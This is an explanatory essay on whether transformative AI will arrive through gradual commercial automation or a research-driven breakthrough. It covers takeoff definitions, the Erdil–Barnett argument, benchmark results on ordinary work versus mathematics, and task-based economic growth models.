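# Whether transformative AI arrives through gradual commercial automation or a discrete breakthrough

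## What "gradual" and "breakthrough" mean here

Transformative artificial intelligence means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Researchers who expect it disagree about how it would arrive. Some think AI will gradually take over ordinary work, with firms buying each new ability as it comes on sale, until AI does most of the work in the economy. Others think the decisive part will happen inside a few AI laboratories, once AI can do the research that produces better AI. Still others think a single discovery could make AI far more capable. Who is right affects both forecasts of when the change will come and plans for keeping AI safe.

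The argument is more than sixty years old. A good part of it depends on the words "gradual", "sudden", "slow" and "fast", which different writers use to mean different things.

### How large a change counts

The usual meaning of the term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered a rough definition and a detailed one. On the rough definition, transformative AI brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The detailed version lists three kinds of AI, any of which would do:

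- AI that could fill every role of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself

None of these requires human-like consciousness or emotions. The second kind would need very broad abilities, but AI could also qualify without many human abilities, for instance by greatly speeding up a few important fields of science. The rough definition is about AI's effects on the world, while much of the detailed one is about its abilities, and Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind,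 since people also call much smaller things "transformative."

Economists have looked for something they can measure. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) use total factor productivity, the usual stand-in for pure technological progress. The research organisation RAND describes it as the growth left over after accounting for extra hours of labour and extra capital. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that, under their definition, AI is transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In the United States, where this growth has been about 1 percent a year in recent decades, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent.

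That definition is stricter in that it is more exact, but it isn't obviously a higher bar than the industrial revolution. Other economic definitions set a much higher one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a common version that requires economic growth to accelerate tenfold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the term only for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Two forecasters can therefore both predict "transformative AI by 2040" even if their dates for the same development would be decades apart.

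### Some words from economics

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A hotel receptionist checks guests in, takes bookings, and calms down people whose rooms aren't ready. Automation means a machine does one of these tasks in the person's place, as when the hotel installs a check-in kiosk. Augmentation means a machine helps the person do the task, as when the receptionist uses a translation app to talk to a guest.

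An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If a hotel raises its prices by 1 percent and loses 2 percent of its bookings, the elasticity of bookings with respect to price is minus 2.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of laundry machines, and a hotel responds by using 1.5 percent more machines per worker. The elasticity is then 1.5, and machines can replace much of the staff. When the elasticity is below one, neither input can easily replace the other, and adding more of the plentiful input raises output only up to a limit set by the scarce one, which is then a bottleneck. One of the main disputes between the accounts that follow is whether the work AI cannot yet do will be a bottleneck on everything else.

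### Three accounts

On the broad-automation account, AI becomes transformative by taking over ordinary work across the economy, step by step. Karnofsky described a form of this route in 2016, in which AI outperforms people in a wide array of jobs. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches a more recent version, the "turbocharged economy", in which AI carries out larger and larger tasks, many sectors grow, and people learn by trial and error how to live with roughly human-level machines. Research of all kinds speeds up but still needs humans. AI may eventually take over AI research, as it does in Forethought's sketch, but by then the economy has already changed a great deal.

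The research-first account reverses the order. AI first automates AI research inside laboratories, and wider change follows. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of research and development helps build more capable research systems, and those speed up the work again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes this loop as plausible. Karnofsky's second route, AI that makes major contributions to science or engineering, is broader because the science could be biology or physics rather than AI research.

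In the single-discovery account, one new idea or method, perhaps from a small group of people, produces a jump in what AI can do. This requires neither wide sales nor automated research. The DeepMind researchers think large jumps are unlikely, but they allow that a big enough paradigm change could make the rate of progress quite different.

People who talk of a "breakthrough" often mean a combination of research-first and single-discovery. In Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion", for example, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces extremely advanced systems. But either can happen without the other. Laboratories could automate their research over several years without any one discovery setting it off, or a discovery could produce a large jump that no feedback loop extends.

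### From Good to Drexler

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, usually gets credit for the feedback argument because of his 1965 essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine". A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Good had already made the argument by 1959, in a passage that appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. He also guessed there that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was close to the critical size, so the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a short time. That guess has held up less well than the argument, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, when it was still far from being able to design its successor.

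In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it outran the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "FOOM". Hanson expected progress to spread over many firms that borrow from and trade with each other. He also thought the first human-level machines would be copies of scanned human brains. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has since moved much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's specific scenario less relevant.

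Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then took up the gradualist case in a 2018 essay on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater abilities or effects. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his reasoning, AI will speed up AI development slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, and people will put the weaker systems to use at each stage. Good and Christiano therefore disagree about how valuable machines will be before they can design their own successors.

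In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, challenged a different assumption common in the debate, that one general-purpose machine would arrive and then act. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" instead, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Building new services is one of these tasks, so AI would speed up AI development, much as Good said. But the improvement would take place across a whole process of research and engineering that people direct, and no single system would need to rewrite itself or pursue long-term goals of its own. Together, the services could still cover every task people want done, at a level above the best human.

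In Drexler's proposal, AI covers tasks piecemeal, as in the broad-automation account, and automates research, as in the research-first account. The proposal also depends on customers not getting much more from one agent that completes a long project by itself than from a set of services they have to fit together. If they do, developers will have a strong reason to build the agent.

### Christiano's test

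Christiano's essay also offered a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one by the size of the economy. As AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.)

Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent, near the world's recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years. The test also allows a one-year doubling to follow immediately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues require far less, so AI could be transformative by their measure for a long time without any takeoff in Christiano's sense.

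AI Impacts checked whether a faster takeoff would be unprecedented. Using historical estimates of world output, it checked whether each doubling came after an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of Bronze Age output are rough, so the exceptions are weak evidence that a fast takeoff has precedents.

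The vocabulary has annoyed people on both sides. The LessWrong writer Raemon complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that newcomers take "slow" to mean a long wait, when it is meant to convey smoothness. A smooth takeoff may even be faster in calendar time. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", which are better terms but still cover several distinctions with one pair of words.

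### Four questions inside "gradual or sudden"

Whether AI ability jumps or rises continuously depends on what it is plotted against. The DeepMind researchers assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They deliberately don't assume that it rises smoothly over time. If AI begins to do the research, research effort could shoot up, and ability would then rise sharply from month to month even if its relationship to effort stayed the same. Their assumption would fail if a model went in one step from being unable to do something to doing it reliably, across many abilities together.

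How fast AI's ability rises is a separate question from whether it rises continuously. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, by Scott Alexander, compares a fast, continuous rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. By that scale, Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably be moderate.

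Where the change happens also matters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, but probably not all of it.

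The last question is whether the public would see transformative AI coming. Progress inside laboratories is easier to hide, and Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would see little of any rapid gains there until a company released something. But laboratories can publish their results, and official statistics can miss a change that spreads across the economy. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by Coyle and Poquiz on how measures of output miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services. AI might therefore be obvious to people throughout their working day but barely show up in the national accounts.

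Four cases show that the answers can combine freely. Two are historical, and the third is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a leading company automates its AI research and has vastly superhuman systems by the end of 2027. The fourth is an imagined economy that automates its work slowly for decades and then finishes the last few tasks quickly.

| Case | Jump or continuous? | How fast? | Where? | Does the public see it coming? |
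|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification of factories | Continuous | Decades | Across the economy | Yes |
| The atomic bomb | Jump in explosive power | A few years | Inside a secret state project | No |
| AI 2027 | Mostly continuous, relative to research effort | Months to a few years | Inside one laboratory first | In part: products are public, the strongest systems are not |
| The last few tasks | Continuous in ability, abrupt in output | Decades, then a few years | Across the economy | The automation, yes; the surge in output, perhaps not |

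Electrification fits the everyday meaning of "gradual" in every column, and its productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. The nuclear bomb fits "sudden" nearly as well. Its jump came from fairly simple principles of physics, and the Reducing Suffering essay *AGI continues default trends* argues that this may make the bomb a poor model for intelligence.

The vocabulary fails for the other two rows. Sarma and colleagues observe that even a date as early as AI 2027's may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because arriving soon is different from arriving in a leap, though readers tend to classify the scenario as sudden change. In the imagined economy, no machine ever makes a leap, but if the elasticity of substitution between automated and human work is below one, the remaining human tasks hold total output down until they are nearly gone, and then output climbs steeply.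 Another LessWrong post, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, describes this possibility, in which AI improves steadily but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to the transformative level. Such a world could double its output in one year without ever having doubled it in four, so it would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

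## The argument that ordinary work matters more than research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a detailed case for the broad-automation account in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They disagreed with the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to talk about research when describing what AI will do for the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which Erdil and Barnett class as research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested that AI could cure all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI might spread throughout the economy, as the transistor did, but expected its effect on science to "surpass everything else".

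Erdil and Barnett argue that research would not be the most valuable use of AI, though they think a technology that did all research and development and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their argument has three premises: research explains little of past growth, firms will use AI where they spend the most on wages, and an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs.

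### How much growth comes from research

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits about 0.2 percentage points of that to research paid for by private firms. Public research spending is much smaller, but its benefits spread more widely, and the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth. That growth was about 0.8 percent a year, so public research adds another 0.2 points. Private and public research together account for about 0.4 points, which is half of total factor productivity growth but only about 20 percent of growth in output per hour.

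About half of the growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job, and know-how spreading between firms.

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. This ratio is close to Erdil and Barnett's estimate that capital deepening contributed about five times as much to productivity growth as private research did. They take the match as support for their estimate, but it supports the estimate only if returns to capital and research diminish equally fast.

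Figures like these may leave out much of the value of research. A firm that invents something keeps only part of the benefit, because rivals copy the idea and build on it. Firms would then spend too little on research, so their low spending would be poor evidence that research has little value.

Erdil and Barnett reply by accepting, for the sake of argument, that research drives all total factor productivity growth, as an influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues assumes. That paper's estimates then imply that the elasticity of output with respect to research spending is about 0.3. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6. If these figures held over a very large range, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much research would double it. Erdil and Barnett prefer a lower figure for research, about 0.12, at which ten times as much research would raise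 output by only a third.

This reply compares equal percentage increases, though, and a 1 percent increase in all labour takes far more workers than a 1 percent increase in research labour. By Erdil and Barnett's own figure, Americans spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. So the AI workers needed to expand all labour by 1 percent could instead expand research labour by 20 percent. Expanding all labour would raise output by 0.6 percent, while expanding research labour would eventually raise it by about 5.6 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, or 2.2 percent at 0.12. The two research figures are somewhat too high because research also needs equipment, and the benefits can take years to arrive.

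Whether ordinary work matters more than research depends on how plentiful AI workers are. While they are scarce, each one probably adds more to long-run growth by doing research than by doing ordinary work. Once they are cheap and abundant, ordinary work can employ many more of them than research can, and it contributes more in total.

### Where firms will use AI

Scarce AI workers may not be put into research even if they would do the most good there. The benefits of research go largely to people other than the firm that pays for it, whereas a firm that automates its own payroll department keeps the savings, at least until its competitors do the same. Erdil and Barnett conclude that developers will earn most of their revenue from ordinary tasks. Automating those tasks would enlarge the economy, and the extra output could then go into more machines and more AI. They think growth might eventually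 reach at least ten times its present rate.

Wage bills help explain which skills AI companies work on. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares software engineers with writers. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. The engineers' total wage bill is about nine times as large, so a company that wants to sell AI labour has good reason to improve its models' coding skills first.

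But code is also a large part of what AI researchers produce, so a developer that cares only about the wage bill will still automate part of its own research early. For example, Erdil and Barnett's own company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces for training AI. It eventually wants to automate all valuable work, but it currently focuses on software engineering.

Critics of the essay give several other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The first AI workers capable of a whole remote job may be expensive to run, so it would make sense to start with the best-paid jobs, and AI researchers earn very high salaries. Few laws require a human to do AI research, while many other fields already reserve some tasks for people or probably will. AI companies also understand their own work better than they understand insurance or logistics, and they have years of internal code to train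 on. They already use AI heavily in their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

Research can also tolerate more failure than most jobs. One excellent idea can make up for a scientist's ten bad ones, but a surgeon can't make up for ten failed operations with one success. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a result about prime numbers that the model of that name had helped to prove. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and the new proof lowered that bound to 186. The result would be just as valuable however many attempts had failed before it.

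Tax work leaves much less room for error. *DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives AI agents 50 professional tax assignments and passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95 percent of the grading criteria. The best model passes on 10.8 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes on 4.8 percent.

Erdil and Barnett can answer most of this by comparing total savings. AI researchers are well paid, but there are so few of them that replacing them all would save much less than replacing a modest share of office workers. That answers well where most of the money will be, but it has little bearing on which jobs are automated first.

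Erdil and Barnett's figures measure economic output, so they can't show that ordinary work would matter more strategically. A government that fears a rival may care more about AI research, chip design and cyberattack than about automating offices, even if automated offices would add more to output. Research in those few fields could shift the balance of power between countries while adding little to national income.

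### How much of research is reasoning

The third premise is about the tasks researchers do. Many people expect AI to automate science early because science looks like abstract reasoning, which AI is already good at. Erdil and Barnett checked this impression against O\*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation and ranks them by importance.

Erdil and Barnett's main example is the medical scientist, whose job O\*NET divides into 14 tasks. They judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, by which they mean work with language, logic or mathematics. These six include writing journal articles, applying for grants and advising doctors. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and following safety rules around toxic materials, which is the most important task on the list. Only one of the five most important tasks, setting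 standards for drug doses and manufacturing, is among the six.

They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and it classified much of the work as requiring either physical presence or complicated computer use. They argue that to replace a researcher entirely, AI would have to operate ordinary software, work with a team, complete long projects and often handle physical equipment. An AI with all those skills could already do many routine jobs. So they expect AI to automate much of the workforce, in several disruptive waves, before it takes over research. They call this kind of takeoff "diffuse" because it would happen across the economy, and "salient" because everyone would notice it.

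The labels are partly guesswork. Erdil and Barnett count teaching medical students as pure reasoning but planning a study of a disease as requiring more than reasoning, and another reader could reasonably swap the two labels. But relabeling a few tasks wouldn't change the general picture of medical research.

The choice of occupation matters more, because medical scientists handle tissue and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers mostly write code, run experiments on computers and read the results. To automate their work, AI would still have to overcome two of the obstacles, managing long projects and working with colleagues, but it wouldn't need to be able to use a microscope or stock a shelf. The third premise is therefore much stronger for research in general than for AI research, which is the only kind the research-first account needs AI to automate early. Erdil and Barnett separately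 argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop AI research from speeding itself up for long.

The premise also concerns full automation. AI that did half of a researcher's tasks might speed up research well before it could replace anyone. But Erdil and Barnett point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated a good deal of research, with marginal gains. The remaining tasks presumably became bottlenecks. This is reasonable evidence about older tools, but AI coding tools were new when Erdil and Barnett wrote in early 2025, and few laboratories had reorganised their work around them.

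### What AI has learned first

Events since then allow a partial test of the third premise. If ordinary work is automated first, AI should have become good at common office tasks before programming and mathematics.

In fact programming and mathematics came first. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* reports that by early 2025 AI was writing 95 percent of the code at a quarter of the new companies in Y Combinator, a programme for startups. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove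 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct.

Erdil, Barnett and their colleague Tamay Besiroglu have since offered an explanation that fits this order rather well. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), they point out that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earns a good grade. The method works best when a computer can do the grading. Software can check a proof or run a program against tests, but it can't easily tell whether a program will be simple to maintain in five years or whether a customer's vague request got the right response.

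On this explanation, the order in which AI automates tasks depends more on how easily someone can grade them than on whether they are research. AI would automate pure mathematics early and laboratory biology late, although both are research. It should also automate some ordinary work, such as reconciling accounts, fairly early.

### Two tests of ordinary work

Two large tests measure how well AI does ordinary paid work, and for a while they gave wildly different answers.

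OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average and produce work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that experts rated the work of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as good as the professional's or better in 84.9 percent of comparisons.

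The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care firm or drawing up floor plans for a new bathroom. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that its staff collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Three reviewers compare each AI attempt with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

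GPT-5.5 managed this on only 6.3 percent of projects, although it had matched or beaten professionals on most of GDPval. This is partly because GDPval consists largely of documents, whereas freelance projects often require video, audio or 3D models, with several files that must be consistent with each other. When Scale Labs analysed the failures of the first agents it tested, 46 percent involved poor-quality work and 36 percent involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. (Some projects failed in more than one way.) For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished room, which came from an image generator and was not based on the model.

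Scores on the index have risen quickly in about a year. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent in November, which is still a minority of projects.

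The table below compares three models on different kinds of work, using figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and Surge AI. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and RoboDojo Sim tests the control of simulated robots.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 72.5% | 97.6% | – |
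| AutomationBench | 12.9% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 6.3% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim | – | 29.8% | 64.9% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | – | 4.8% | – |

A 50 percent score in mathematics and a 50 percent score in business workflows aren't equally impressive, and a stricter pass mark would lower any of these scores. Still, GPT-5.5 could solve most of a set of problems that almost no person could, while it failed at almost nine in ten of the workflows and even more of the freelance projects. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will automate ordinary work first.

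Many of the most common jobs are physical, including Erdil and Barnett's own example of retail work. AI is getting better at controlling robots fast: Fable 5.2's score on RoboDojo Sim is more than double the previous version's 27.6 percent. But the test takes place in a simulator, and a shop would also need an affordable robot that could work safely around customers. If physical jobs can't be automated until such robots are available, AI could take over research done on computers while people still do most physical jobs.

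How long a job takes a person doesn't help much in predicting when AI will automate it. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

A researcher at Epoch AI found the same unevenness in early 2026 when trying to automate parts of the job. According to Epoch AI, Claude wrote a passable but flawed article, then struggled to copy and paste a finished one from Google Docs into the newsletter service Substack. ChatGPT managed the copying but invented the footnotes. Agents have improved a good deal since then. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3 percent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating ordinary computer software that gives partial credit.

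### Tasks and whole jobs

So far the comparison has been between tasks, but Erdil and Barnett predict when AI will take over jobs. In their later essay with Besiroglu, they say software engineering may be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates.

They compare AI to compilers, which turn human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. Compilers took over nearly all machine-code writing decades ago, but employment of software engineers still grew because engineers moved on to work compilers couldn't do. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to take over writing the vast majority of code in a similar way, leaving engineers to decide what to build, plan features and coordinate with other teams. Only an AI that could do nearly everything a person does at a computer would replace engineers completely, and by then it would probably have taken over a large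 share of other office jobs.

This reply saves the prediction but makes it much harder to test. Almost any occupation has a few tasks that AI can't do, so early success in programming or mathematics would never count against the prediction. To make it testable, someone would have to say in advance how much of a job AI must do before the job counts as automated.

Scores on ordinary work need the same caution. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, which is how many freelancers find out what the client wants. On the freelance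 marketplace Upwork, clients have been asking for new combinations of skills. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study done with Upwork, found that AI-related projects there have larger budgets and take more hours.

AI research also still needs humans for some tasks. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) before its release and found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results a computer can verify. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

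### Two claims that can come apart

Erdil and Barnett claim that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work at every stage, including after AI can do research. They also claim that AI will take over a large part of the general workforce before it takes over research. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, AI might learn to do research first and still create most of its economic value through ordinary work.

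The test scores barely weaken the claim about value. AI became good at mathematics early, but few people pay for proofs, and its rapid progress on freelance projects suggests that it will soon be able to do much more paid work. The claim is weaker for the period when capable AI workers are scarce, since research may then be a more valuable use of them. Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to speed up science mainly by automating the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. If that is right, even a cure for cancer might depend more on broad automation than on automated researchers. The scores can't show whether it is right, because they measure what AI can do, not which use of it produces the most value.

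The evidence is worse for the claim that ordinary work will be automated before AI research. AI became very good at several of the main tasks in AI research while it was still failing at most freelance projects and business workflows. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about whole jobs, since people continue to do essential parts of both AI research and ordinary office work. But AI research is done mostly on computers, and the work of much of the general workforce is not, so AI research seems quite likely to be automated before shop work or nursing.

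AI research and office work might also be automated at around the same time. AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. If other remote work follows at a similar speed, office jobs could be automated within a year or two of AI research, in either order. Erdil and Barnett expected repeated waves of job losses to change public opinion about AI well before it transformed the economy. If the gap is that short, there may be time for only one such wave, or none.

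## How automating one task after another changes growth

AI's effect on growth depends heavily on the work it hasn't taken over yet. Economists study this with a model in which output requires many different tasks and machines do more of them over time. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied the approach to AI.

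### An economy of tasks

In this model, a firm uses either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they become cheaper for one task after another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that the switch itself adds almost nothing to output, because a firm switches when both options cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at the task faster than a person would have.

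Total output depends on all the tasks together:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. (The full version also gives each task a weight.) An economy with two equally important tasks shows what σ does. Machines start doing a hundred times as much of the first, while the amount of the second stays the same.

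- If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles. It can never more than double, however much of the first task the machines do.
- If σ is 1, a product replaces the sum in the formula, and output rises tenfold. There is no ceiling, but the next tenfold rise takes another hundredfold increase in the first task.
- If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold, and the economy could even manage without the second task.

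When σ is below one, the scarce task is a bottleneck, which Jones and Tonetti call a "weak link". The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines wouldn't have saved it. Zeira's version had no bottlenecks of this kind because it set σ at one, while Jones and Tonetti set it well below one.

### Why the last tasks matter most

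The effect is easiest to see if tasks can't replace each other at all. Suppose that producing anything takes fixed amounts of every kind of work, and that people who lose a task to machines move to the tasks that remain. If machines make a share s of the work k times as fast, then:

Output per hour = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of an hour-long job ten times as fast, the job takes 33 minutes, and output per hour is 1.8 times what it was. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program.

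| Share of work automated | Output per hour if machines are 10 times as fast | Output per hour if their speed is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No ceiling |

At 50 percent, it hardly matters how good the machines are. At 99 percent it matters enormously.

If machines of unlimited speed take over one percentage point of the original work every year, output per hour grows faster each year even though the pace of automation stays constant. Output rises by 1 percent in the first year. It takes 50 years to double, and by then it is growing by about 2 percent a year. It rises by 11 percent in the year that automation goes from 90 to 91 percent, and doubles in the year that automation goes from 98 to 99 percent.

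This imaginary economy would barely pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Its output doubles over the four years in which the share of tasks automated rises from 92 to 96 percent, and that doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling begins. If automation sped up near the end, the takeoff could count as fast.

Growth rises steeply at the end only if machines are vastly faster than people and the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Either assumption may be wrong. If machines are only ten times as fast as people, growth in output per hour never gets above about 9 percent a year. If later tasks are harder, so that machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human work each year, growth stays constant and some work is always left for people.

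The past looks more like this second pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They also estimate that total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less over that period if machines had taken over no new tasks. But this automation didn't speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric power, engines, antibiotics and computers.

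A similar effect can occur inside a single job. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. People are better at debugging code they wrote themselves, so if AI writes the code and debugging then takes twice as long, the programmer saves no time. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in a cluster of linked tasks like these may therefore add little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds much more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence. It finds that the steps people hand to AI tend to be adjacent, as we would expect if handing over isolated steps were hardly worth the effort.

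### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, total output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three sets of tasks.

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
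|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used in March 2026, unlimited free software would make the United States about 1 percent richer, and unlimited cognitive work would make it 19 percent richer. These gains are surprisingly small, partly because the calculation assumes that former office workers contribute nothing anywhere else. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 19 percent would become about 48 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since not all of them would be good at the remaining jobs.

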